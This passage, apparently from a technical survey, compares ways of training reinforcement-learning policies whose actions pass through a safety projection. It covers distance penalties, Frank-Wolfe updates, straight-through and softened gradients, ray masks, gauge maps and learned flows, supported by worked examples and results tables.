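| Navigation | Per-sample loss | −51.3 | −26.3 | −26.1 | −28.2 | −28.9 |
| Navigation | Penalty critic | −51.3 | −31.7 | −31.0 | −36.1 | −42.0 |
| Energy management | Reward penalty | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
| Energy management | Per-sample loss | −26.5 | −21.6 | −15.6 | −13.6 | −18.4 |
| Energy management | Penalty critic | −26.5 | −14.6 | −12.7 | −14.4 | −12.6 |

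Adding a penalty improved results substantially when the projection was part of the policy. With the penalty critic, the best results rose from −66.3 to −44.3 on the quadrotor and from −26.5 to −12.6 in energy management. With the per-sample loss, the best result in navigation rose from −51.3 to −26.1. If all of the published spread comes from differences between the seven training runs, these gains are about 3.0, 1.8 and 2.3 standard errors, respectively. The penalties also reduced the convergence problems that had spoiled several runs without a penalty.

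These best results are somewhat inflated, because Markgraf and colleagues chose the best of four weights using the same test returns they report, while the plain versions had only one attempt. But the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky choice of weight, since 31 of the 32 penalised results for the policy version are better than the corresponding plain result.

The choice between the per-sample loss and the penalty critic is much less certain. Markgraf and colleagues argue that the penalty critic is better when good actions are in the interior, and the per-sample loss when they are on the boundary. The best results fit this pattern, but the differences between the two are small compared with the spread. On the quadrotor, the largest difference is about one standard error.

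The published tables also contain an error. For energy management, the per-sample results for TD3 and A2C are identical to the last digit at every weight, so one set must be a copy of the other. The mistake is more likely in the A2C table, because it also lists different results for the reward penalty and the penalty critic, which should be equivalent for A2C. The per-sample row for energy management is therefore unreliable.

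The number of corrections partly indicates where the proposals ended up. On the quadrotor with c = 2, the per-sample loss raised the return by 17 points, but the filter still corrected 192.5 actions on average, compared with 199.7 before. This is consistent with the loss moving proposals close to the boundary but not across it. The penalty critic reduced the count to 134.9, and the reward penalty reduced it to 45.9. In navigation, however, the per-sample loss roughly halved the corrections, so many of its proposals must have crossed the boundary.

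Neither remedy removes the extra training time of the policy version, because the code still projects every sample in the batch. The second critic added almost no further time, and a penalty in the reward added no measurable time.

### How to set the weight

Published penalty weights range from 0.1 to 100,000, and they don't transfer between tasks. The weight converts squared action distance into reward, so it depends on the units of both. If an engineer multiplies all rewards by 1,000, the penalty needs a weight 1,000 times larger to have the same effect. Scaling every action coordinate to a similar range before computing the distance prevents the coordinate with the largest numbers from dominating it.

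The engineer can choose a reasonable first value for the weight c in the per-sample loss from quantities that the training code should already log. The penalty's gradient has length 2c‖u − a‖, and c can be set so that this is about as long as a typical critic gradient at the executed action. In the box example, the distance is 1 and the critic's gradient has length √2, so c ≈ 0.7. The engineer can then try weights several times smaller and larger, and compare the returns measured with the filter running.

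The per-sample loss worked with a wide range of weights on the pendulum and in navigation. On the quadrotor, the larger weights helped but a weight of 0.1 did not.

The reward penalty was much more sensitive. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 worsened the return from −11.5 to −45.5, even though the plain version needed almost no corrections by the end of training. The size of the penalty may explain this. The pendulum's control input can be as large as 8, so if the penalty uses these units, one correction of 4 at that weight reduces the reward by 32, nearly three times what the plain policy lost in a whole episode. A few such corrections early in training could dominate what the critic learns.

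The penalty critic can avoid part of this problem. Markgraf and colleagues include the weight in the critic's training target and report that it strongly affects how stably the critic learns. Because the sum of penalties is proportional to the weight, an engineer can instead train the penalty critic with c = 1 and multiply its gradient by the desired weight in the policy update. The engineer can then also change the weight during training without waiting for the critic to adjust. If the penalty is part of the reward, the code should at least store rewards and distances separately so that it can recompute old records under a new weight.

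### When a penalty pulls the policy away from good actions

For a single free action and a flat boundary, the per-sample loss does not change the executed action as long as the proposal stays outside the boundary. If the best safe action is on the boundary, the loss moves the proposal closer to that action and does no harm. The loss becomes harmful when several states share the network's parameters.

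Suppose the first coordinate of the proposal is u₁ = vx, where x describes the state and v is a parameter shared across states. In state A, x = 1 and the best safe action is on the boundary at 1. In state B, x = 0.4 and the best action is 0.9. With the filter running, v = 2.25 is ideal because the filter reduces the proposal in A from 2.25 to 1, and the proposal in B is already 0.9.

A per-sample loss with c = 1 penalises the excess of 1.25 in state A and lowers v. If B's value is −(a₁ − 0.9)², v converges to about 1.17. The executed action in A is still the best one, but the action in B falls to 0.47, which reduces its value by 0.19. With c = 0.1, the reduction is only 0.04. A penalty can therefore reduce the return in states where the filter never intervenes, although a larger network could avoid this by fitting both states.

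A penalty critic or a reward penalty can also change the executed action directly. Both penalise safe actions that lead to corrections later, even when those corrections are harmless. In energy management, the reward penalty with c = 1 eliminated all corrections, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The building presumably did better when the policy could operate at its limits and let the filter make the last adjustment.

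The rounding that helps a penalty critic reach the interior becomes harmful when the penalty weight c is large. In the box example with the critic's peak at 3 and the same blur of 0.5 in the penalty, the best safe action is (1, 0). With c = 1, the critic's outward slope of 4 at the boundary exceeds the penalty's inward slope of 0.40. With c = 20, the penalty's slope is larger than the critic's there, and the executed action settles at 0.79, where the value is −4.89 instead of the −4 at the best safe action.

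Policies that sample their actions have this problem even with an exact critic. If the policy's mean is on the boundary, about half of its samples fall outside, and a reward penalty moves the mean inward to avoid them. A per-sample loss on the mean doesn't have this effect. In navigation, where the best actions are on the boundary, every penalty reduced A2C's return. The smallest reward penalty lowered it from −19.5 to −22.0, and the largest to −56.1.

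How much of this loss is acceptable depends on whether the filter will stay on after training. If it will always run, corrections are harmless in themselves, and the engineer should use the smallest weight that lets training progress. If the policy may have to run without the filter, its proposals must be safe on their own, and a larger weight can be worth the lower return. No weight changes the projection's Jacobian, so the normal component of the critic's gradient still doesn't reach the policy while the proposal is outside the safe set. Walter and colleagues instead modify the projection's backward pass to obtain a full-rank Jacobian.

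## Updating the policy without the projection's exact derivative

A distance penalty brings a proposal back towards the safe set but doesn't use what the critic has learned about the actions inside it. An engineer can use that knowledge by changing how the training code computes the policy update. The filter still corrects every action before the system executes it, so a poor substitute for the projection's derivative can slow or misdirect learning but can't make an executed action unsafe.

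### Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation

Lin and colleagues turned the policy update into a regression problem in their algorithm, Neural Frank-Wolfe Policy Optimization (NFWPO). For each state in the training batch, the code does the following:

1. It projects the proposal u to the executed action a, without differentiating the projection.
2. It computes the critic's gradient g at a.
3. It finds the safe action c that lies furthest in the direction of g, meaning the one that maximises cᵀg.
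4. It sets a reference action ã = a + α(c − a), with α between 0 and 1.
5. It takes one gradient descent step on ‖u − ã‖², treating ã as a constant.

The reference action is always safe because it lies on the straight line between two safe actions. Steps 3 and 4 come from the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 algorithm for optimising a function over a convex set. With linear constraints, step 3 is a linear program. For a box, c is the corner selected by the signs of g.

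In the box example, g is (−1, −1), so c is the corner (−1, −1). With α = 0.1, the reference action is (0.8, 0.35), which is inside the box. If the regression's step size is also 0.1, the proposal's first coordinate falls from 2 to 1.76 in the first update and drops below 1 in the ninth. The method also works at corners. The proposal (2, 3), which gets no gradient through the exact projection, has the reference action (0.8, 0.8).

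The gradient of the regression loss splits into two parts:

2(u − ã) = 2(u − a) − 2α(c − a)

The first part is the gradient of the per-sample loss with a weight of 1. The second is a Frank-Wolfe step from the executed action, which still points inward at the boundary if the critic assigns a higher value to an interior action. NFWPO can therefore bring a proposal inside when the squared penalty alone would stop at the boundary. If the critic's peak is at 3 instead of 0.5, the reference action is (1, 0.35), and the proposal approaches the boundary from outside. As with the per-sample loss, correcting the proposal in one state can worsen the action in another.

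The choice of c depends on the direction of g but not on its length. In a box, the gradients (−0.001, −1) and (−1, −1) give the same c. If the critic is almost flat in one coordinate, noise can determine the sign of its slope there, and the action still takes a full step in that coordinate. With a fixed α, the steps also don't shrink near an interior optimum, so the action keeps hovering around it.

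A projected gradient step would avoid both problems. Its reference action is P(a + ηg), which is (0.9, 0.4) in the box example with η = 0.1. This requires a second projection instead of the search for c. NFWPO already needs a projection in step 1, so the usual reason to prefer Frank-Wolfe, that it needs no projection, doesn't apply.

In the published pseudocode, the critic's training target evaluates the critic at the policy's raw proposal for the next state, as in ordinary DDPG, but the critic learns only from executed actions. Engineers who implement the pseudocode can remove this mismatch by projecting the proposal first.

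### What the convergence proof covers

The proof applies to a simpler version with a finite number of states, where the policy is a table with one freely adjustable action per state. The table starts with safe actions, and each update moves an action part of the way towards another safe action. The step size is proportional to the Frank-Wolfe gap:

gap = (c − a)ᵀg

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when no small move within the safe set improves the critic's estimate to first order. At (1, 0) in the box example, where ascent through the exact projection gets stuck, the gap is 2. When the critic's peak is at 3, (1, 0) is the best safe action and the gap is 0. An engineer can therefore log the gap to tell harmful plateaus from harmless ones without working out which constraints are active.

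Lin and colleagues prove that no update makes the policy worse in any state, and that the smallest gap, combined over all states, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T updates. They assume that the critic is exact and that rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the action. A gap of zero means the policy has reached a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

The proof doesn't cover the neural network, the regression step, the learned critic or the fixed α. It also doesn't cover bringing an unsafe proposal back into the safe set, because the actions in the table never leave it.

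The paper also states that NFWPO is equivalent to DDPG when there are no constraints, but its proof replaces the search for c with an ordinary gradient step. The equivalence can't hold for the steps exactly as described above, because cᵀg has no maximum over an unbounded set.

### Returns against DDPG and later algorithms

Lin and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds. The table gives average returns over the last ten evaluations, each of ten episodes. Higher values are better in every column. "Projection only" means the filter corrects the actions but the policy update doesn't account for the filter.

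| Method | HalfCheetah | Two-joint arm | Bikes, five stations | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFWPO | 6,513 | −4.76 | −15,132 | 13,771 |
| DDPG, projection only | 2,747 | −11.15 | −16,123 | 1,514 |
| DDPG, distance penalty in the reward | 3,065 | −8.66 | −16,123 | 9,010 |
| DDPG with OptLayer | 1,399 | −7.25 | −16,686 | 1,668 |
| SAC, projection only | 4,874 | −10.50 | – | – |

NFWPO had the highest return on every task, but much of its lead over OptLayer may be because OptLayer updated its policy less often. The network task is a fairer comparison because all the algorithms updated their policies once every 50 steps, and NFWPO and OptLayer both used batches of 16. NFWPO's return on that task was still about eight times OptLayer's. The distance penalty also helped on this task, but only for some seeds.

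The tabular version did well on the smaller, three-station bike-sharing task, where the optimal policy is known. Its return was −1,673, compared with −2,255 for DDPG with projection only and −2,308 with the distance penalty. Even this experiment doesn't match the proof exactly, because it used a learned critic and the listed settings give a Frank-Wolfe rate of 0.05 instead of a step size that depends on the gap.

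The 2021 NFWPO paper builds its main comparisons on DDPG and leaves out TD3, which had been available since 2018. When Kasaura and colleagues retested NFWPO in 2023, TD3 with a differentiable projection beat it on HalfCheetah. The 2021 results are still good evidence that NFWPO can escape the zero-gradient effect, but they are weak evidence that it is the best way to train a policy.

### Treating the projection as the identity

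A simpler remedy is to project the action as usual but replace the projection's Jacobian with the identity matrix in the policy update. This is often called a straight-through gradient. The update then moves the proposal along g, the critic's gradient at the executed action. This method uses the critic only at safe actions, unlike the hybrid that differentiates the critic at raw proposals.

In the box example with a step size of 0.1, the first coordinate falls by 0.1 per step, reaches the boundary after ten steps and continues to the optimum. For a single free action and a concave critic, this method is lazy projected gradient ascent, also called dual averaging. With suitably small steps, the executed action approaches the best safe action, even when the best safe action is on the boundary.

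The proposal may never settle. If the critic's peak is at 3, the gradient's first component at the executed action is 4, so the proposal moves outwards by 0.4 per step. The executed action's first coordinate doesn't change, so the gradient never shrinks. After 100 steps the proposal's first coordinate is 42. If the critic's peak then moves back to 0.5, the proposal needs another 410 steps to return to the boundary. This is similar to integrator windup in control engineering, where a controller keeps accumulating an error that its actuator can't correct.

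Shared parameters make the problem worse. Suppose u₁ = vx, where x describes the state and v is a shared parameter that starts at 2. In state A, x = 1 and the critic's peak is at 3. In state B, x = 0.4 and the best action is 0.2. The best value of v is 1, because any larger value leaves the executed action in A unchanged and makes the action in B worse. The exact gradient brings v down to about 1. Replacing the projection's derivative with the identity preserves the outward gradient from state A, so v grows without limit. The executed action in B then ends at 1, where its value is −0.64, compared with −0.04 when v = 1.

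A per-sample loss can limit the drift. With a weight of 1 and the critic's peak at 3, the loss's gradient balances the critic's when a single free proposal reaches 3. A hyperbolic tangent at the network's output also limits the proposal.

Walter and colleagues tested the identity as a replacement for the Jacobian of the ray mask, a filter that pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set. For closest-point projection, they kept the exact Jacobian and added the per-sample loss. The ray mask's Jacobian already has full rank, so the filter weakens the gradient without eliminating it, and the identity could only strengthen that gradient. Using the identity closed the gap to unfiltered training on the quadrotor. However, two of ten runs failed to converge on the pendulum, one on the quadrotor and two in energy management, while every run with the unmodified ray mask converged.

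They suggest that the stronger gradient acted like a higher learning rate in the two balancing tasks and pointed the wrong way in energy management, where some of the highest-reward actions are unsafe. These results show that the identity can destabilise training, but not how well it would work with projection.

### Softening the projection only for the gradient

*SAGE* keeps part of the normal signal. During training, it passes the policy's output u through a softened projection, which finds the action ã that minimises

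½‖ã − u‖² + (κ/2) · (sum of squared constraint violations at ã)

The weight κ sets how heavily the softened projection penalizes violations. For one flat constraint with a normal of length 1, the projection removes κ/(1 + κ) of the violation. Its Jacobian multiplies the normal component of the gradient by 1/(1 + κ) and leaves the tangential components unchanged. With κ = 9, the proposal (2, 0.5) in the box example moves to (1.1, 0.5), and the gradient keeps a tenth of its normal component, however far the proposal is outside the box.

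The softened action can still be unsafe, so an exact projection follows before execution. In *SAGE*, three carriers move a shared payload, and each follows a decision tree that an engineer can inspect. A quadratic program projects their combined actions onto constraints designed to prevent collisions. In training, the policy samples a proposal around the softened action, and the exact projection corrects that proposal. Deployment uses only the trees and the exact projection.

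The policy update is a variant of PPO, so it doesn't backpropagate a critic's gradient through the executed action. Softening instead helps by moving the centre of the sampling distribution closer to the safe set. In the box example with a standard deviation of 0.5, moving the centre from (2, 0.5) to (1.1, 0.5) raises the share of samples with a safe first coordinate from 2.3% to 42%. The number of samples needed for the expected gradient to match its standard error falls from about 2,600 to about 50.

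The table gives averages over nine simulated transport scenarios. The last column is the share of the trees' raw actions that broke a constraint.

| Training method | Success | Collision steps per 1,000 | Payload dropped | Unsafe raw actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% | – |
| Exact filter | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% | 24.2% |
| Exact filter and softened projection | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% | 12.4% |
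| Exact filter and team update | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| Exact filter and both changes | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% | 14.2% |

The team update makes each robot's separate policy update more consistent with an update for the whole team. It doesn't address the projection, yet it recovered almost as much of the success rate as softening did. Softening had a larger effect on the share of unsafe raw actions.

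The reductions during training of 48.8% in violations and 85.2% in correction size overstate what the trees learned. Under deployment conditions, the violation rate fell from 0.29 to 0.21 (about 28%) and the average correction from 0.21 to 0.13 (about 38%). Much of the larger improvement during training probably came from the softened projection, which moves proposals towards the safe set before the exact filter measures the correction.

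The experiment compares a softened projection inside the policy with a filter left out of the policy update. None of the five variants differentiates through the exact projection, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of restoring its lost gradient. Trials with two humanoid robots and a human partner showed that the full system can run on hardware, but they did not compare training methods.

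### Smoothing the constraints

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) smooths the executed action itself. The policy solves an optimisation problem that predicts the system's behaviour several steps ahead, and it explores by randomly disturbing this problem. With exact constraints, many disturbances lead to the same boundary action, so the policy has no ordinary probability density. Gros and Zanon therefore replaced the constraints with an interior-point barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the action approaches the boundary. A parameter τ sets the barrier's strength.

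For any τ above zero, the solution stays strictly inside the safe set, and the Jacobian has full rank under standard regularity conditions. As τ goes to zero, the solution approaches the exact one and the Jacobian can lose rank again. Gros and Zanon used τ = 0.01 in their simulations.

Full rank doesn't guarantee a useful signal. Applying the same barrier to the projection in the box example, with τ = 0.01, moves the proposal (2, 0.5) to an executed action with a first coordinate of 0.990, and about 1% of the gradient's normal component survives. Far outside the boundary, the surviving fraction is roughly τ divided by the square of the excess, so doubling the excess cuts the signal to a quarter, and the proposals that most need correcting get the weakest signal.

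A larger τ preserves more of the gradient but changes the actions more. With τ = 0.1, about 7% of the normal component remains, but a first coordinate of 0.5, which was already safe and optimal, becomes 0.40. Softening the projection keeps the derivative consistent with the action the system executes, but applying an exact filter afterward removes this consistency.

Smoothing the objective instead of the constraints can leave the plateau in place. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which a network predicts a number y, and a solver chooses w between 0 and 1 to minimise yw. The solution jumps from 1 to 0 as y rises past zero. Adding μw²/2 to the objective makes the derivative nonzero for y between −μ and 0, but below −μ, w stays at 1 and the derivative is zero. The smoothed problem projects −y/μ onto the interval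 from 0 to 1, so it has the same plateau as other projections.

Veviurko and colleagues smooth the safe set only when computing the derivative. They replace the set near the executed action with a smooth one whose boundary is perpendicular to the correction u − a. At a corner, this leaves one normal direction instead of several, so the Jacobian loses at most one direction.

For the proposal (2, 3) in the box example, this normal points along (1, 2). If the critic's peak is at 3, the gradient at the corner is (4, −2). This is perpendicular to the normal, so it remains intact and the proposal can start moving towards the best action on the edge. With the original critic, the gradient is (−1, −2), which is parallel to the normal and vanishes. Veviurko and colleagues therefore add a distance penalty that acts along the normal. In their predict-and-optimize experiments, the method clearly outperformed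 the exact Jacobian on non-linear problems and at least matched existing methods on linear ones. They did not test it on reinforcement learning.

### Fidelity against surviving signal

The table compares the methods for a single free proposal at (2, 0.5), with exact critics and a step size of 0.1. The softened method evaluates the critic at the exact executed action and uses the softened projection only for the Jacobian. NFWPO has no entry in the second column because it uses regression instead of a Jacobian.

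| Method | Normal component kept | Steps to reach the box | Proposal if the critic's peak is at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact projection | 0% | never | first coordinate stays at 2 |
| Barrier, τ = 0.01 | about 1% | just under 400 | drifts outwards, ever more slowly |
| Softened, κ = 9 | 10% | 100 | moves outwards by 0.04 per step |
| Identity | 100% | 10 | moves outwards by 0.4 per step |
| NFWPO, α = 0.1 | – | 9 | approaches the boundary |

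The more closely a smoothed derivative follows the true projection, the less of the signal normal to the boundary it keeps. A stronger signal restores useful corrections sooner, but also pushes proposals outwards faster when the critic prefers an unsafe action. Softening the derivative while keeping the filter exact only slows this drift. NFWPO avoids the drift because its reference action is always safe, but it discards the size of the critic's gradient and adds a fixed pull towards the safe set.

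An engineer can also vary the smoothing during training. *SAGE* schedules κ to make the softened projection gradually stricter. This gives the policy a stronger normal signal early on, when that signal is likely to matter most. However, at κ = 99 only 1% of the normal component remains, so a proposal that is still far outside the boundary will move very slowly.

### Drawing actions until one is safe

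A policy that samples its actions can use acceptance-rejection sampling instead of projection, drawing proposals until one satisfies the constraints. The accepted proposal is also the executed action, so there is no action aliasing and the return varies with every coordinate.

The method takes little compute when actions are quick to check and most draws are safe. In the box example, with a mean of (2, 0.5) and a standard deviation of 0.5, the policy needs about 52 draws on average to find a safe action. If the standard deviation falls to 0.25, it needs about 32,000. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) identifies two problems with a low acceptance rate. The policy needs many draws, and it usually covers the safe set poorly, which reduces its return. The paper's algorithm, ARAM, adds a second training objective to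 raise the acceptance rate as the policy learns.

Rejection also changes the probability of each action. The density of an accepted action is its original density divided by the probability that a draw is safe, which depends on the policy's parameters. Gros and Zanon point out that estimating the gradient of this probability generally requires further sampling, which is slow when every safety check requires solving an optimisation problem. With an exact advantage, the contribution of this gradient to the basic score-function gradient averages to zero, because it is the same for every accepted action in a state. But PPO's probability ratios and SAC's entropy term still depend on the acceptance probability.

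A real-time controller must also limit the number of draws, so it needs a fallback when none is safe. If the fallback is projection, the plateau returns in the states where the policy's proposals are furthest from the safe set.

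## Replacing the projection with a map that keeps every direction

Rejection sampling can fall back on projection, but a designer can also replace the projection. The executed action doesn't have to be the closest safe one, as Kasaura and colleagues point out, because the policy can learn to adjust its proposals to whatever correction follows.

Most alternatives start from a safe centre c, a point inside the safe action set, and move each proposal along the ray from c through that proposal. In the box example, c is the origin. The network can propose any action with |a₁| ≤ 3 and |a₂| ≤ 3, and these actions form the feasible set.

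### Stopping at the boundary

α-projection leaves safe proposals unchanged and pulls an unsafe one towards the centre until it reaches the boundary. In the box example, this means dividing an unsafe proposal by its larger coordinate:

P(u) = u / max(|u₁|, |u₂|)

α-projection moves the proposal (2, 0.5) to (1, 0.25), where the critic's gradient is (−1, −0.5). The Jacobian has the rows (0, 0) and (−0.125, 0.5), so the gradient that reaches the policy is (0.0625, −0.25). This gradient is perpendicular to the proposal because every unsafe proposal on the same ray leads to the same executed action. α-projection therefore keeps part of the normal component but loses the component along the ray.

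The gradient can therefore rotate the proposal around the centre but can't move it closer to it. With small steps, the proposal settles near (2.06, 0) and the executed action settles at (1, 0). The value there is −0.25, the same as under closest-point projection.

Kasaura and colleagues write that the gradient doesn't vanish in their illustration because different rays lead to different actions. That is true, but *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* classifies this kind of radial clipping as rank-deficient. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the action space, so a differentiable map that sends a whole region onto the boundary can't have full rank in that region.

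α-projection does help at corners, because it loses only one direction however many constraints meet there. The proposal (2, 3), which gets no gradient through closest-point projection, becomes (0.67, 1) and can slide along the edge to (0.5, 1). If the critic's peak is at 3 instead of 0.5, the executed action moves round the corner to (1, 0), the best safe action. With a single action coordinate, however, α-projection and closest-point projection are the same map, and both lose the whole gradient.

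### Shrinking the feasible set into the safe set

A ray mask moves safe proposals as well as unsafe ones. Let d be the direction from c to the proposal, and let λ_u, λ_s and λ_f be the distances along it to the proposal, the safe boundary and the feasible boundary. Walter and colleagues define the general mask as

g(u) = c + ω λ_s d

where ω is between 0 and 1 and increases with λ_u. The linear ray mask uses ω = λ_u/λ_f. In the box example it divides every proposal by 3, so (2, 0.5) becomes (0.67, 0.17). Its slope along the a₁ axis is 1/3 everywhere, and the policy reaches the optimum (0.5, 0) by proposing (1.5, 0).

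The smaller slope makes learning slower. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes 2.2% of the remaining error, compared with 20% for a safe proposal under closest-point projection. The factor of 1/3 applies twice because it scales both the gradient with respect to the proposal and the resulting change in the executed action. A step size nine times larger would compensate exactly in this example, but no single step size would do so when the factor differs between states.

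Walter and colleagues prove that, for a convex safe set, the Jacobian of any ray mask has full rank wherever the mask is differentiable. The result excludes a tiny ball around the centre, where the mask maps every point to the centre.

The proof describes an action by its distance from the centre and its angles. The mask changes only the distance, so in these coordinates the Jacobian is triangular. Its diagonal entries are 1 for each angle and the positive slope λ_s ∂ω/∂λ_u for the distance. Since none of these is zero, the matrix is invertible, and converting back to ordinary coordinates doesn't change its rank.

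The paper also concludes that, for two balls with the same centre, the linear mask weakens the gradient only along the ray. This is true for derivatives with respect to the angles, but not for derivatives with respect to the action's own coordinates. The mask multiplies all of those coordinates by the same factor, so it weakens the gradient equally in every direction. The full-rank theorem doesn't depend on this conclusion.

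### Squashing along the ray

Full rank doesn't guarantee a strong gradient. Radial squashing, which Kasaura and colleagues proposed as a variant of α-projection, replaces the sudden stop at the boundary with a hyperbolic tangent:

P(u) = c + tanh(‖u − c‖/‖b − c‖)(b − c)

where b is the point at which the ray crosses the boundary. The proposal (2, 0.5) becomes (0.96, 0.24). Along the a₁ axis, the slope is 0.07 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. With a step size of 0.1, a proposal at (3, 0) needs about 450 updates to reach 2 and about 80 more to enter the box.

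The hyperbolic ray mask of Walter and colleagues is nearly the same map. It uses

ω = tanh(λ_u/λ_s) / tanh(λ_f/λ_s)

so the edge of the feasible set lands exactly on the edge of the safe set. In the box example the denominator is 0.995, which hardly changes anything. Walter and colleagues chose this function to disturb safe actions as little as possible, but that works only near the centre.

| Map | (2, 0.5) becomes | Slope along a₁ at 2 | Slope along a₁ at 3 | Safe proposal (1, 0) becomes |
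|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest-point projection | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| α-projection | (1, 0.25) | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Linear ray mask | (0.67, 0.17) | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0.33, 0) |
| Radial squashing | (0.96, 0.24) | 0.07 | 0.01 | (0.76, 0) |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | (0.97, 0.24) | 0.07 | 0.01 | (0.77, 0) |

### The gauge map

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, developed a similar map for controllers that keep the frequency of a power grid within limits. Their network outputs a "virtual" action v whose coordinates all lie between −1 and 1. For a safe set that contains the origin in its interior and consists of all w with Fᵢᵀw ≤ gᵢ for every i, the gauge function is

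γ(v) = maxᵢ Fᵢᵀv/gᵢ

This is the factor by which the set must grow or shrink for v to lie on its boundary. The gauge map then rescales v:

G(v) = (‖v‖∞ / γ(v)) v

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest coordinate of v in absolute value. The map keeps the direction of v. It places a virtual action that is halfway to the edge of its cube halfway to the edge of the safe set. Tabas and Zhang prove that each safe action corresponds to exactly one virtual action. In the box example, dividing the proposal by 3 gives the virtual action (0.67, 0.17), which the map leaves unchanged, so the result is the same as with the linear ray mask.

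The safe action sets of a power grid might not contain the origin, so Tabas and Zhang shift each set by the action of a simple linear controller. They design this controller together with a region of states where it can keep the grid despite any disturbance within assumed bounds. As long as the state is in the interior of this region, the controller's action is in the interior of the safe action set, so it can serve as the centre without further optimisation.

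The resulting policy is safe, has a closed form and can approximate any safe policy. It is also differentiable almost everywhere, except where the active constraint changes and the maximum in γ has a kink. On a simulated grid with nine nodes, DDPG with the gauge map found a lower-cost policy than robust linear control and outperformed DDPG with penalties for violations. Neither comparison involves a projection, so the results don't show how much the full-rank derivative contributed.

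### What these maps cost

**Finding the centre.** For linear constraints, Kasaura and colleagues use the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the safe set, and store it with the training data so that later updates can reuse it. A zonotope's definition includes its centre. The centre is harder to find when the safe action set is defined only indirectly, through the states that an action could lead to.

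Walter and colleagues tried two approximations for this case. One fits a large zonotope inside the safe set and uses its centre. The other finds the closest safe action, continues in a straight line to the far side of the set, and takes the midpoint. The midpoint method changes only unsafe proposals, so the executed action can jump at the boundary. Applied this way in the box example, the linear mask would keep (0.99, 0) but send (1.01, 0) to (0.34, 0).

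The final return with the zonotope was −251 on a quadrotor task and −8,793 on an energy task, compared with −432 and −79,594 with the midpoint. Walter and colleagues conclude that a smooth map matters more than rare corrections. The pendulum task is the cleanest test of that idea because the centre is exact under either method, and both had a final return of −8 there.

The slope of the linear ray mask also depends on the centre's position. Suppose a single action can range from −3 to 3 but only values from 2 to 3 are safe. With the centre at 2.5, the mask has a slope of 1 above the centre and 1/11 below it. The gauge map avoids this imbalance because it measures distances in the cube of virtual actions. Rescaled to the same input range, it has a slope of 1/6 on both sides.

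A one-to-one map has to move some safe proposals, because if they all stayed where they were, no safe actions would be left for the unsafe proposals. The policy can learn to compensate, for example by proposing (1.5, 0) to produce the action (0.5, 0). But you can't simply add the map to a network trained without it, and the map shrinks exploration noise along with the proposals.

Closest-point projection makes boundary actions easy to reach, because any proposal far enough out lands on the boundary. With radial squashing, the executed action only approaches the boundary as the proposal grows without limit. If the critic's peak in the box example is at 3, proposals capped at 3 can reach (0.995, 0), with a value of −4.02 instead of −4 at the boundary. The difference in value is small, but the squashing function's slope there is only 0.01, so the last part of the approach is slow. The linear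 ray mask reaches the boundary exactly when the proposal is on the edge of the feasible set. A network that uses a hyperbolic tangent to stay within that set reaches the edge only by saturating its output.

*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* bounds this loss for its own map, which scales the distance from the centre by a function r that approaches 1 for distant inputs. Suppose the best action lies on the boundary at a distance t from the centre, and the objective changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the network's output can lie up to a distance M ≥ t from the centre, the loss is at most L(1 − r(M²))t. The paper also proves that the map creates no false optima in the interior wherever it is differentiable, unlike the projection, whose plateau traps a proposal at (2, 0).

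### Learning the map from samples

*FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) trains a neural network to produce the map. The network is a normalising flow, a chain of invertible steps that turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one. Each step leaves some coordinates unchanged, then scales and shifts the others by amounts that depend on the unchanged coordinates and on the state. This makes the step's Jacobian triangular, and because the scale is always positive, the diagonal has no zeros.

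Before reinforcement learning starts, the flow f learns to turn points spread evenly over a cube into safe actions. Its parameters then stay fixed. The policy outputs a point z in the cube, the flow converts it to the action f(z, s), and the flow's Jacobian ∂f/∂z replaces the projection's in the policy gradient. In the box example, dividing the proposal by 3 would be a perfect flow, but so would dividing by 3 and then rotating by a quarter turn. The flow's training measures only how well the distribution of its outputs matches that of the safe actions, so it doesn't determine which safe action each point represents.

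This method needs no safe centre and could also handle sets that aren't convex, but it needs samples of safe actions. For the two-joint arm, drawing random actions and keeping the safe ones would discard 96% of the draws. Brahmanage and colleagues instead sampled by simulating a particle bouncing around inside the safe set, which produced a million samples in up to five minutes. For the bike-sharing task, they compiled the constraints into a diagram that represents all 23,751 valid allocations.

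That number equals the number of ways to distribute 25 empty spaces among five stations. Brahmanage and colleagues say they use the same scenario as Lin and colleagues, with a total of exactly 150 bikes. Both facts support the explanation that OptLayer's gradients vanished on this task because the safe set is a simplex with no gradient at its corners.

A learned map is approximate. In the table, accuracy is the share of the flow's outputs that are safe, and coverage is the share of safe actions that the flow can produce.

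| Task | Accuracy | Coverage | Time to train the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 99.98% | 97.85% | about 10 minutes |
| HalfCheetah | 97.25% | 78.01% | about 2 hours |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 87.89% | 81.61% | about 1 hour |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 86.58% | 83.58% | about 2 hours |
| Bikes, five stations | 85.56% | 82.35% | about 1 hour |

On HalfCheetah, the policy therefore can't produce about a fifth of the safe actions. When the flow's output is unsafe, a quadratic program projects it before execution. The critic learns from the projected action, but the policy update evaluates the critic at the unprojected one. FlowPG therefore has a mild form of the hybrid design's mismatch, which is greater on tasks where the flow is less accurate.

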